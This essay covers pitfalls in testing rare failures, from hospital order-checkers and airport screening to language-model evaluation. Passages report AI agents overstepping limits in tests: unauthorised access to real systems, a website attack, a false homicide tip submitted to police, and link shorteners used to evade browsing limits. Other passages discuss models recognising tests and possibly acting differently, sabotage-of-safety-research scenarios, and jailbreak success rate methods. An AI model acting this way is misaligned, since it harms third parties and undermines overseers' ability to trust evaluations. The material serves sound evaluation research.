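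Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people overlook causes missing from a fault tree. People may fail to think of the missing causes, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust that whoever drew the diagram included the main ones. Trusting an expert's diagram is reasonable, and this trust would affect a regulator who reads a finished list more than the engineers who wrote it. Failing to think of a cause would affect both. In either case, asking reviewers whether a list "looks complete" is a weak check. Having them write their own list before they see the existing one is better.

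### Do rare categories crowd out ordinary ones?

Testers searching for missing categories can add more and stranger cases to a test set while paying less attention to ordinary failures. This can happen as early as the hazard analysis, as it did when the hospital teams overlooked omitted doses. In the order-checker's results, ordinary orders accounted for about 5,000 expected failures a year and the dangerous pair for only 10. Driving systems also fail in ordinary conditions. In the Michigan simulation, Autoware stopped in an intersection on a green light, in daylight and dry weather.

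However, rare conditions can be more dangerous per mile even when most crashes happen in ordinary ones. Suppose that 80% of a fleet's crashes happen in clear daylight, but so do 95% of its miles. The other 5% of miles, such as those driven on foggy nights, then produce 20% of the crashes, which makes them nearly five times as dangerous per mile. The company still has more crashes to prevent in clear daylight.

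The usual reply to the objection is that injected cases should supplement an ordinary random sample, not replace it. If testers can check 2,000 orders and use 200 for the dangerous pair, their estimate for ordinary orders is only about 5% less precise. If they instead used 1,800 for rare categories and kept 200 ordinary orders, a checker that fails on 0.5% of ordinary orders would pass all 200 about 37% of the time, and the hospital could overlook 5,000 failures a year. So the objection is right about tests that divide the orders badly, and testers can meet it by fixing the size of the ordinary sample first.

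If a team's list of hazards omits an everyday failure and the grader checks only for hazards on the list, a random sample doesn't help. Shebl and colleagues conclude that such teams probably need sources of information besides their own experience. If the antibiotic teams had read the incident reports before they began, they would have found omitted doses there.

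## What goes wrong when scenarios are unrealistic or recognised as tests?

Individual test cases can mislead testers even when the test set covers every category on their list. Some cases describe situations that can't happen or that no system could handle. Others are possible but look so much like a test that the person or program being tested behaves differently from usual.

### Scenarios that no system could handle

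Suppose that a child runs out from behind a parked van 5 metres ahead of a car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour, or 11.1 metres per second. If the car takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s², its stopping distance is

11.1 × 0.2 + 11.1² / (2 × 8) ≈ 9.9 metres.

A test scenario may include a collision that no braking software can prevent. If testers count it as a failure, every car loses the same point, and the result doesn't help anyone choose between them.

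Testers usually screen out scenarios with unavoidable crashes by comparing the system with a reference driver. United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep their lane by themselves, describes a competent and careful human who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. If this driver would have avoided the crash, the car must avoid it too. But a computer can react much faster, so the comparison also screens out some crashes that a good system could prevent.

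Testers can also drop every case that all available systems fail, but this hides weaknesses that the systems share. If every order-checker on the market lacks the same foreign brand name, testers will drop the orders with that name, even though a well-informed pharmacist would have caught them.

Whether a collision is unavoidable also depends on when the scenario starts. A careful driver might have slowed down beside the parked vans, and at 25 kilometres an hour the same car can stop in 4.4 metres, before it reaches the child. If the test always begins at 40 kilometres an hour and testers discard the case as unavoidable, they never find out that the car passes parked vans too fast. They can instead start the scenario earlier, or keep it as it is and grade the car on its impact speed. Full braking reduces that speed from 40 to about 32 kilometres an hour, which makes a serious injury less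 likely.

An AI agent that can't complete a task often looks for another way and may go beyond what the testers meant to allow. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to confirm that every cybersecurity challenge is solvable in principle. In spring 2026, the company reviewed the environments it uses to train its models and flagged more than 10% of them for problems including broken tasks and rewards a model could get by cheating.

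### When a realism filter removes the tail

Search algorithms and language models produce many scenarios that make no sense, so testers filter them. They may ask experts to reject implausible cases, or have a program reject whatever differs too much from past data. But real rare events also look odd, so these filters can remove them too. For example, patients with rheumatoid arthritis normally take the drug methotrexate once a week. Doctors have mistakenly prescribed it daily, and patients have died. Yet a reviewer might reject a test order for a daily dose on the grounds that no doctor would write it.

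Filtering out scenarios that reviewers find implausible can change a result more than chance does. Suppose the order-checker misses 20 of 200 injected orders, and reviewers then reject 40 of the 200 as implausible, including 15 that it missed. The failure rate falls from 10% to 3% (5 in 160). The lower figure is better if the rejected orders were nonsense, but if they were merely unusual, the reviewers have removed 15 real failures from the result.

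A fixed limit on severity can also exclude events that have already happened. The Federal Reserve's guide for the volatility index VIX normally keeps scenarios below the peak the index reached during the COVID-19 pandemic. A regulator setting capital requirements has reasons to want moderate scenarios, but a tester looking for weaknesses does not.

Loose filters instead let through implausible cases, like those Chang and colleagues found in most of the medical studies they reviewed. Testers can check a filter by running it on real incidents. If it rejects 30 out of 100, it is too strict. They can also ask reviewers how a case could happen rather than whether it looks typical. For example, a reviewer could justify keeping the methotrexate order by explaining that the doctor picked "daily" from a menu where it is next to "weekly".

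### Why people miss rare targets

Airports inject scenarios into live work through threat image projection, in which a scanner's software occasionally inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener raises an alarm, the software shows a message that the threat was fictional, and the screener checks the bag again without the fake image. If the screener lets the bag through, the software shows a message that they missed a threat. The airport gets a record of each screener's detection rate, and screeners get practice with objects that most of them will never see in a real bag.

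Injected threats also make screeners more alert, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner measured this prevalence effect in 2005 by asking volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

A simple model shows how this can happen without any loss of skill. Suppose each bag gives the screener an impression of danger, x, which follows a bell curve centred on 0 for harmless bags and on 2 for bags with a threat, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The screener raises an alarm if x is above a threshold c. Raising c from 1 to 1.5 increases the share of threats missed from 16% to 31% and reduces the share of harmless bags stopped from 16% to 7%.

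If a share π of bags contains a threat and d is the distance between the two curves, the threshold with the fewest errors in total is

c = d/2 + (1/d) ln[(1 − π)/π].

If missing a threat is as bad as stopping a harmless bag, the best threshold is c = 1 when half of the bags contain a threat and c = 2.9 when one bag in 50 does. At the higher threshold, the screener misses 83% of threats. If missing a threat is instead 49 times as bad as stopping a harmless bag, the best threshold for one threat in 50 is again 1.

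This model fits the baggage-image experiments that Wolfe and colleagues published in 2007, in which the volunteers' threshold changed but their ability to tell threats from harmless objects did not. It also helps explain why David Gur and colleagues found no prevalence effect in 2003, when 14 readers looked at chest images and the share with a given abnormality ranged from 2% to 28%. Their measure of accuracy covers all possible thresholds, so it would not reveal a shift between them.

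Another objection is that volunteers who press "no target" hundreds of times may simply press it too fast. When Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let people correct their last answer, the effect nearly vanished. But in a later study with harder baggage images, people missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves.

The effect also occurs among professionals. In 2013, Wolfe and colleagues tested 125 newly trained American airport screeners, who detected a larger share of the threats when half of the simulated bags contained one than when at most one in 20 did. That year, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe also reported an experiment in a breast-screening service. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the radiologists' normal work, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists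 later read all 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

A test rich in threats can therefore make people look better than they are at work. Importance weights don't correct this, because they assume that the response to a scenario doesn't depend on how often it appears. If 1,000 women with cancer attended the screening service, it would miss 120 cancers at the miss rate from the test session, but 300 at the rate from normal work. In the hospital, more frequent threats don't affect the order-checker if it handles each order separately, but they do affect the pharmacist who reviews its output.

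People can also perform worse under test conditions than in normal work. In a 2008 study by Gur and colleagues, nine radiologists read mammograms more accurately in the clinic than in the laboratory, perhaps because no patient depended on their laboratory answers. Injecting test cases into normal work avoids both problems if the cases look real and remain rare.

Threat image projection partly meets these conditions. Screeners don't know which threats are fictional until they respond, so they stay alert to real ones too. But the detection rate applies only while the projection is running, and would probably fall if the airport switched it off. The rate also overstates performance if screeners learn to spot inserted images, for example because a knife lies across the edge of a suitcase or the same few pictures keep coming back.

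### Measuring whether a language model recognises a test

A language model usually starts each test without any memory of the others, so it can notice that a single situation looks staged but not that threats have become frequent. Evaluation awareness refers to a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, or to its reasoning that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of both from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

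The researchers mainly wanted to find out whether a model working as a research assistant at an AI company would sabotage safety research. They used Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model plays the user and makes up the output of the tested model's software tools. It often invented unrealistic details, such as suspiciously convenient tools, so the researchers copied the instructions, tools and message patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. In a typical scenario, the tested model has to prepare training data that will make its successor less likely to protect itself.

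To measure unprompted awareness, the researchers had another model scan the transcripts for any mention of a test, and people checked the passages it flagged. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 17.1% with it. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3% of cases, respectively. GPT-5 never did, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning. Even an explicit mention can be weak evidence of awareness, because the models often raised the idea and then carried on as if the situation were real.

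Petri makes it harder to count how often the target suspects a test, because the model running the test often rewinds the conversation and tries again when the target becomes suspicious. Counting only the final attempt therefore gives a lower figure than counting all of them.

The researchers measured prompted awareness by asking models directly. In one version, a model saw two transcripts and chose the one more likely to come from a test. In another, it received a single transcript, presented as its own past conversation, and classified it as a test or real use. For comparison, the researchers used records of the institute's staff working with Claude Code. They also had the simulation imitate the tasks in those records, to tell whether a model was reacting to the simulated surroundings or to the task.

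When the task was ordinary, the three Anthropic models could hardly distinguish the simulation from real work. In the paired comparison, the best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models recognised the sabotage scenarios much more often, and often explained that the situation was unusually sensitive. More realistic surroundings therefore didn't remove the cue, which was the high-stakes task itself.

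Souly and colleagues think such suspicion may be unavoidable, since companies probably don't yet give models many tasks of this kind. They add that it need not invalidate the test, because a model later given the same tasks for real would have the same grounds for suspicion and would probably behave as it had in the test. This argument is good if the task is the only clue, but it fails if the model can see something in real use that the test lacks, such as years of authentic company files.

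None of the four models clearly sabotaged the research. An automatic grader flagged a few cases, but every one that people reviewed was a false alarm. The researchers point out that a model might sabotage research only when it is very confident that nobody would catch it, so we can learn little from this result about a model that recognises the test.

### Unspoken awareness, or recognition of a format?

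A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites later results from the UK institute on Claude Opus 4.6. When asked after an interaction, this model identified 45.5% of tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested unprompted in 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A developer who tracked only unprompted mentions would have concluded that awareness was falling.

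Researchers therefore look for awareness in a model's internal activity. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, recorded this activity in six open models while each read 16 pairs of sentences such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They used the average difference in activity between the two kinds of sentence as a direction, and scored other prompts by how far the activity lay along it. The AUROC, the chance that a random test prompt scores as more test-like than a random real one, was above 0.7 at the best layer of each model, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

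However, at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no mention of being tested, and the internal score was almost useless for predicting which answers would. When the researchers pushed the activity of four models towards the "evaluator" side, three of them mentioned tests more often, as predicted, so the direction is related to the idea of being tested. But the real prompts came from chats and the test prompts from published benchmarks, which differ in style as well as purpose, so the detector may have partly measured style.

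In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) separated a prompt's format from its purpose. They first asked 37 open models to classify transcripts as tests or real use. The best reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. They then used 5,733 prompts covering all four combinations of format and purpose, including real requests written like exam questions and tests written like casual chat. The best model reached only 0.622 on these prompts, and several that had done well before fell to about chance. Gemma 2 9B, for example, fell from 0.676 to 0.508. It recognised more than 90% of the tests in exam format, but it also called nearly every real request in that format a test.

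This shows that many published awareness scores mix recognition of tests with recognition of exam formatting. The difference matters to testers because formatting is easy to fix, while a suspicious task is not. The finding doesn't show that internal awareness is an illusion. In the same study, detectors that read internal activity stayed above 0.98 even after the researchers had reworded prompts so much that the models' own answers were worse than guessing.

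A detector of unspoken test awareness is hard to check because nobody knows which prompts the model recognised as tests. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create a case where they would know. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training discouraged the model from mentioning tests or the sign in its reasoning, and the sign then served as a hidden label for the prompts it recognised as tests.

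Without further instructions, the model added the sign to 91% of its answers on a well-known multiple-choice exam, 8% of its answers to real chat messages, and none of its answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. When the instructions described the interaction as a test, the HarmBench figure rose to 94%. The researchers then tried ten detectors like the one Heidari and colleagues used, and two other families of methods, but none could reliably predict when the sign would appear. The sign may not correspond perfectly to what an ordinary model would recognise as a test. But the cues here were obvious, and detectors that fail on them are unlikely to find subtler awareness.

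### Does a model behave differently because it recognises a test?

When a model recognises a test, the result is distorted only if the model behaves differently because of it. If the model suspects a test but gives its usual answer, that answer is still useful evidence. To find out whether suspicion changes the answer, researchers have to keep the request the same and change only what the model believes about the situation.

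Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests in several versions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. The drop to 13.2% is what one would expect if models behave better under observation, but that wouldn't explain the lower figure for situations described as real. The models may have become more careful whenever a sentence emphasised consequences. This comparison doesn't support, as a general rule, the researchers' description of test results as an optimistic upper bound on safety.

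They also gave one small model 2,587 pairs of requests that differed only in whether the situation was real or hypothetical. Clear refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7% in the hypothetical version, but compliance stayed at about 11%. The model mostly gave ambiguous answers instead, so fewer refusals did not mean more harm. Only one of the 15 correlations between the study's measures was significant. Models that were better at detecting tests tended to be less resistant to the framing of a request, with a strong correlation of −0.79.

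Other evidence is also mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite one experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which similar edits had at most a small effect. According to the financial news site Upstox, Anthropic reported that suspecting a test had a "moderate effect" on Claude Opus 4.6's safety-related behaviour. The company still thought it could detect important problems, partly because it also examined the model's internal activity and its behaviour in trial use.

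Developers and testers sometimes judge that a result isn't worth reporting. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for withholding full results from scenarios that tempted Claude Haiku 4.5 to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. The model's output often mentioned that it was being tested, and the test used many variants of just three stories, so Anthropic assumed that the model also recognised the test when its output didn't mention it. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model for a similar reason.

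### When a test reaches the real world

The surest way to make a test realistic is to run it in the real world, but failures there can have real consequences. If a hospital puts fictional orders into a pharmacist's queue, someone must make sure no nurse gives the drugs to a patient. Airports handle this well, because a fictional bomb exists only on the screen and the software identifies it as fictional within seconds. Tests of AI agents on the live internet have had weaker safeguards.

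In one test, the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its normal practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

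Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents, in which models had internet access only because of a configuration error. A testing partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. They gained unauthorised access to real systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that one model attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

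These models appear to have mistaken the real world for a test, the opposite of the mistake testers usually worry about. Anthropic's preliminary explanation in August was that the models interpreted signs of a real connection as consistent with a simulation. The company also blamed the models' recklessness and the test itself, which had given them false information. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

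In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed a further group of cases, which it considers much less severe. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four types:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
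- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a web-browsing tool.

Not all of these cases arose in tests, but the best-known one did. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It filled in the tip form and claimed to remember someone who matched the description, although the page gave none. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

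In another case, Claude Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee during a researcher's statistics project, which was internal use and not a test. Bot Mutiny's account doesn't classify two further cases as either internal use or tests. In one, a model ran commands on a university's server after failing to reach a tool it needed. In the other, a model used access tokens it had found in the settings of a local government's property map.

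Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact. The false tip never reached detectives because a filter marked it as spam, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). That was luck, since the test itself had no safeguard to stop the form from being submitted. Anthropic didn't discover the tip until September 28, and the police called the delay unacceptable.

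The company's August rules for outside testers address several of these problems. Cybersecurity tests should normally run without internet access, and testers should check the isolation before each one. The prompt should state which targets and actions are allowed. It should give limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"), because such claims can be false. A monitor that has been given the limits should end any run that crosses them.

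After the October cases, Anthropic also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Testers can replace live websites with copies, where a false tip harms nobody. But a copied police site that never answers, or that has no working links to other sites, gives the model another reason to suspect a test.

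## How can scoring and selection distort the results?

Testers can get a wrong failure rate even from realistic scenarios that nobody recognises as tests. The grader may misjudge outcomes, or the testers may have picked the cases in a way that disadvantages one system. A system can also get a perfect score on dangerous cases by raising an alarm every time.

### When experts disagree about the right answer

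Ordinary cases usually have a settled answer because people have handled thousands like them, but rare cases often fall outside the rules people wrote for ordinary ones. Suppose a heart specialist deliberately orders the dangerous pair of drugs for a patient who has taken both for years and has a blood test every week. One pharmacist wants an alarm because the combination can kill. Another thinks the specialist knows the risk and a needless alarm makes doctors more likely to ignore the next one.

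Such disputes can greatly change the result. Suppose the pharmacists agree that 170 of the 200 injected orders need an alarm but disagree about the other 30. The order-checker misses 8 of the 170 and raises no alarm for 12 of the 30. If all 30 needed an alarm, its failure rate is 10% (20 in 200). If none did, its alarms for the other 18 were mistakes, and the rate is 13% (26 in 200). The rate is 4.7% (8 in 170) if the disputed orders are excluded.

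Testers who look for difficult cases tend to collect disputed ones. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used pairs of sentences that five people had each labelled, for example as contradicting each other. When the researchers kept only the pairs that were hard for a language model, the labellers had agreed less often on those that remained. Using a stronger model generally lowered agreement further. The researchers couldn't tell whether the remaining pairs were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

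In tests of language models, people often dispute whether a request is harmful at all. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten prompts that an earlier study had used as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activities. They found one prompt that would clearly break the rules if answered, seven that were borderline, and two that were clearly harmless. The earlier study reported that attacks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but with prompts like these, that figure is poor evidence that the models were unsafe.

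Testers can reduce the problem by asking several experts to judge each case independently, before anyone sees what the system did. They can also write down the scoring rule in advance, such as requiring an alarm for every order with the pair unless the doctor has recorded a reason and a date for the next blood test. Without a fixed rule, a developer who dislikes a result can argue that the failed cases didn't count.

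In *RefusalBench*, a test of how language models respond to biology requests, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) fixed the prompts and scoring rules before the test. Three language models graded each answer on a five-step scale from full help to no usable answer. In the main comparison, no grader came from a company whose models were being tested. The three graders each gave a different grade to 257 of 12,684 answers (2%). The researchers report that in 256 of these, the graders disagreed only about the type of refusal, which hardly affected the refusal rate. However, agreement among three language models is weaker evidence than agreement among three biologists, because the models may share mistakes.

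Where experts still disagree, testers can report the disputed cases separately, as with the 30 orders above. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more opinions on such cases and scoring a system on how well it predicts the spread of opinion. Such a score is useful for a program that advises people, but the order-checker has to either raise an alarm or not, so the hospital must eventually choose a rule.

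### A grader that works in the test and fails on real traffic

Even when the right answer is clear, graders make mistakes, and their effect depends on how common failures are. Suppose a grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good outcomes. The table compares an injected test, where 1 in 10 outcomes is a failure, with real traffic, where 1 in 10,000 is.

| | Injected test | Real traffic |
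|---|---|---|
| **Outcomes** | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| **Failures** | 1,000 | 100 |
| **Failures the grader flags** | 900 | 90 |
| **Good outcomes the grader flags** | 90 | 9,999 |
| **Share of flags that are correct** | 91% | 0.9% |
| **Share of outcomes flagged** | 9.9% | 1.01% |
| **True failure rate** | 10% | 0.01% |

The grader seems excellent in the injected test because its 90 false flags almost cancel out the 100 failures it misses, so the measured failure rate of 9.9% is nearly right. On real traffic, the same grader gives a failure rate about 100 times too high because false flags far outnumber real failures, as they can with rare types of traffic conflict.

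Grading errors can also distort a reweighted estimate. The order-checker failed on 9 of the 1,800 ordinary orders in the test, or 0.5%. The grader would catch about 8 of these failures but also wrongly flag about 18 correct results, so the estimated failure rate on ordinary orders would be 1.4%.

On real traffic, people reviewing every flag would have to read 10,089 outcomes to find 90 failures, and they would still miss the ten that the grader didn't flag. For even half of the flags to be correct, the grader could wrongly flag only about one good outcome in 11,000. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 33,000 good outcomes without a single false flag, so an injected set with a few hundred harmless cases is far too small.

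### Correcting for known error rates

If testers know the grader's error rates, they can correct the measured failure rate. Let π be the true failure rate, t the share of failures that the grader catches, and e the share of good outcomes that it wrongly flags. The share of all outcomes that it flags is then

f = tπ + e(1 − π),

and solving for π gives

π = (f − e) / (t − e).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for failure rates. It correctly gives a failure rate of (0.099 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 10% in the injected test and (0.010089 − 0.01) / 0.89 = 0.01% on real traffic.

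To use the formula, testers have to estimate t and e from a calibration set of outcomes that both people and the grader have judged. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to calculate a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in these estimates. They also explain that the formula suits injected tests because it stays valid when failures are more common in the calibration set than in use, provided that t and e stay the same.

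Some other corrections fail in this situation. A simple one takes the average difference between the human and automatic results in the calibration set and adds it to the automatic result for real traffic. In the injected test, that difference is 10% − 9.9% = 0.1 percentage points. The grader flags 1.01% of real traffic, so the corrected estimate is about 1.1%, roughly 110 times the true rate.

The Rogan–Gladen formula is still unreliable when failure rates are very low. The grader wrongly flagged 90 of the 9,000 good outcomes in the injected test, so the 95% confidence interval for e runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%. This uncertainty hardly matters in the injected test, where the corrected failure rate stays between about 9.8% and 10.2%. On real traffic, the corrected rate could be anything from below zero to 0.23%, which is 23 times the true rate.

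The formula is also unstable when the grader is weak (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). If a grader flags 30% of failures and 25% of good outcomes, testers divide by the difference, 0.05, which makes any error in f 20 times as large. Lee, Zeng and colleagues used seven language models to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. None was accurate enough to beat using the human judgements alone, though one grader they tried was accurate enough on an easier set of questions.

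A grader that flags nothing may have missed failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studies a grader for AI agents that handle transactions in conversation. The grader recognised only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure, and in one batch it flagged nothing. The paper concludes that such a result can't be used to bound the true failure rate without human judgements. If people had already shown that the grader catches 20% of individual failures, zero flags in 3,000 independent conversations would give an upper bound of 3 / (0.2 × 3,000) = 0.5%. But the 20% must hold for the failures in that batch, and a grader may miss every failure of a new kind.

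### When attack success rates can be compared

Companies often compare attack success rates to argue that one language model is safer than another, or that one attack method is more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many of these comparisons are unsound. The researchers treat a measured rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on what the attackers want, what they can do, and what counts as success. Two measured rates can be compared if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and the rates are valid estimates of them. The researchers call the first condition conceptual coherence.

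One of their examples violates the first condition. A study of the model Llama 2 13B Chat reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack method and 31% for a rival called GCG. The new method sent each harmful request under 49 different settings and collected eight answers under each, 392 in all. A program picked the most harmful-looking answer, and the attack counted as a success if the grader judged that answer harmful. GCG spent 500 steps improving a string of text to add to the request, but then got only one answer.

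With so many attempts, even a very weak attack will usually succeed. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial that measures survival after two years for one treatment and after three years for the other. Counting the best of 392 answers is reasonable for studying a patient attacker, but the rival attack should get the same number of attempts. The researchers suggest testing 392 of the 500 strings that GCG produced during its search.

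Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how much repetition alone can achieve. In an earlier study of 17 attack methods, Llama 2 7B Chat gave an answer judged harmful to 31% of 160 plain requests when each was sent once. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers much more random, the model gave at least one such answer to 83% of them. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88%, with about 50 attempts per request. The two studies used different graders, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. Researchers who credit an attack's success to its design should first show that it beats sending the plain request 50 times.

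The second condition fails when the grader makes different mistakes on different systems. Suppose two models each give a harmful answer to half of the requests, and the grader judges 80% of each model's answers correctly. For the first model, it catches 76% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of safe ones, so the measured rate of harmful answers is (76% + 16%) / 2 = 46%. For the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The second model looks much worse, although both are equally safe. Applying the Rogan–Gladen formula with each model's own grader error rates corrects both measured rates to 50%.

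In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), an automatic grader sorted answers to 100 unsafe prompts into refusing, hedging or engaging. Anthropic's models often directed the user to sources of support instead of plainly refusing. The grader counted these answers as engaging, although they didn't provide the harmful help. A comparison based on these labels would have penalised the models for how they refused.

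Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend that testers report the grader's accuracy separately for each model and each method of attack. Testers who only want to find weaknesses don't need to do this. Even a valid comparison is weak evidence if the attack breaks safe and unsafe systems alike.

### Sets built from one system's failures

Suppose two order-checkers, A and B, each miss 10% of orders with the dangerous pair, and their misses are unrelated. The hospital runs A on 2,000 such orders and keeps the 200 it missed as a difficult test set. On this set, A misses 100% and B misses about 10%. If the hospital had built the set from B's misses instead, the results would have been reversed.

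*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) argues that when people build a language test from a chosen model's mistakes, that model's score doesn't measure its ability, because the test was designed to make it fail. Phang and colleagues used 18 language models and four sets of questions to examine whether such a test can fairly rank other models.

One study used each of 18 models in turn as a filter. The researchers trained many simple programs to answer questions using only the model's internal representation of each question, which is a list of numbers. They removed the questions that most of the programs got right, then repeated the process with new programs until few easy questions remained. Then they tested separately trained versions of all 18 models on the remaining questions.

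The filtered sets were harder for nearly every model. On one set of sentence pairs with three possible labels, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. But filtering with a model usually lowered that model's own score the most. No model rose in the ranking when it was used as the filter, and all but the weakest, which had little or no room to fall, dropped several places.

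The rest of the ranking also changed with the choice of filter, partly because all the models scored between about 35% and 45% on the two sets of sentence pairs after the strongest filters. With scores that close, a few questions could move a model several places, so the hardest test is not always the best one for choosing between systems.

Phang and colleagues found signs of the same unfairness in questions that people wrote to fool a particular model. In two rounds of the ANLI dataset, people wrote questions to fool the model RoBERTa-Large. It scored clearly below chance on them, while most other models scored about at chance. Only two of the models in the study had been targets, so this evidence is weaker than the filtering results. All the models date from 2021 or earlier, but the mechanism doesn't depend on their age.

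The researchers recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the filter model to measure how hard the set is. Filtering with several different models may spread the disadvantage, but it costs more and still favours disputed questions. A simpler option for the hospital is to draw orders with the dangerous pair at random from its records, without looking at how any checker handled them.

Selection can also make a system appear to improve when it hasn't changed. Suppose a language model answers each of 1,000 prompts badly half the time, at random. Testers run each prompt once and keep the roughly 500 that produced a bad answer. If they run the same model on these prompts again, it answers about half of them well. A developer could present the unchanged model as a new version and report that good answers rose from 0% to 50%. To avoid this, testers should rerun the old version on the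 selected prompts and compare the new version's results with the results of that rerun.

### When developers reuse the test

A test set also loses value when developers use it to improve the system. Suppose the order-checker misses 20 of the 200 injected orders because of foreign brand names, and the developers add only those 20 names to its list. The checker now catches all 200 orders, but it may still miss every other foreign name. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.5% on the miss rate, but that bound is invalid because the developers built the new version to catch these orders.

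The same thing can happen when developers see only the total score. Suppose they try 20 versions that each miss 10% of such orders, and the versions' mistakes are unrelated. Each version misses 20 of the 200 orders on average, but the luckiest will miss only about 12. If the developers choose that version, they will report a failure rate of about 6%. Real versions resemble each other, so the effect is usually smaller, but it grows with the number of versions they try.

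Phang and colleagues cite earlier experiments on a related problem. Models trained on adversarial questions did better on other adversarial sets but worse on questions from different sources, so a system can improve on adversarial tests without improving in general. In other work they cite, models did better after training on adversarial data from many successive rounds.

ANLI's three-round design shows one remedy. Between rounds, the researchers trained a model on the questions collected so far. People then wrote new questions to fool that model, and these measured the failures that remained after training.

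The hospital could likewise give half of its injected orders to the developers and withhold the other half until the final test. Once the developers have seen a withheld order, it belongs in the regression suite. But collecting a new set of 200 takes two years, so the hospital should use the withheld set as seldom as possible and report how many versions of the system it has tested on that set.

### Passing by always raising the alarm

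A checker that raises an alarm for every order catches all 200 injected orders, but it would also raise a million alarms a year, and doctors would soon stop reading them. A language model can also get a perfect safety score by refusing every request. The equivalent in driving is a car that stops for no good reason, as Autoware did at a green light.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes a milder form of this problem. Its harmfulness scale puts refusals in the lowest category, and the Claude models it tested had low harm scores partly because they refused most often. The paper recommends reading harm scores together with refusal rates.

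Testers can detect this with matched harmless cases, which are like the dangerous ones but without the danger. If an order combines the painkiller with a blood thinner under a foreign brand name, the hospital could write a second order with the same patient, doses and comments, but replace the blood thinner with a harmless drug whose foreign name looks similar. A checker that raises an alarm for both orders has reacted to the unfamiliar name, not the interaction.

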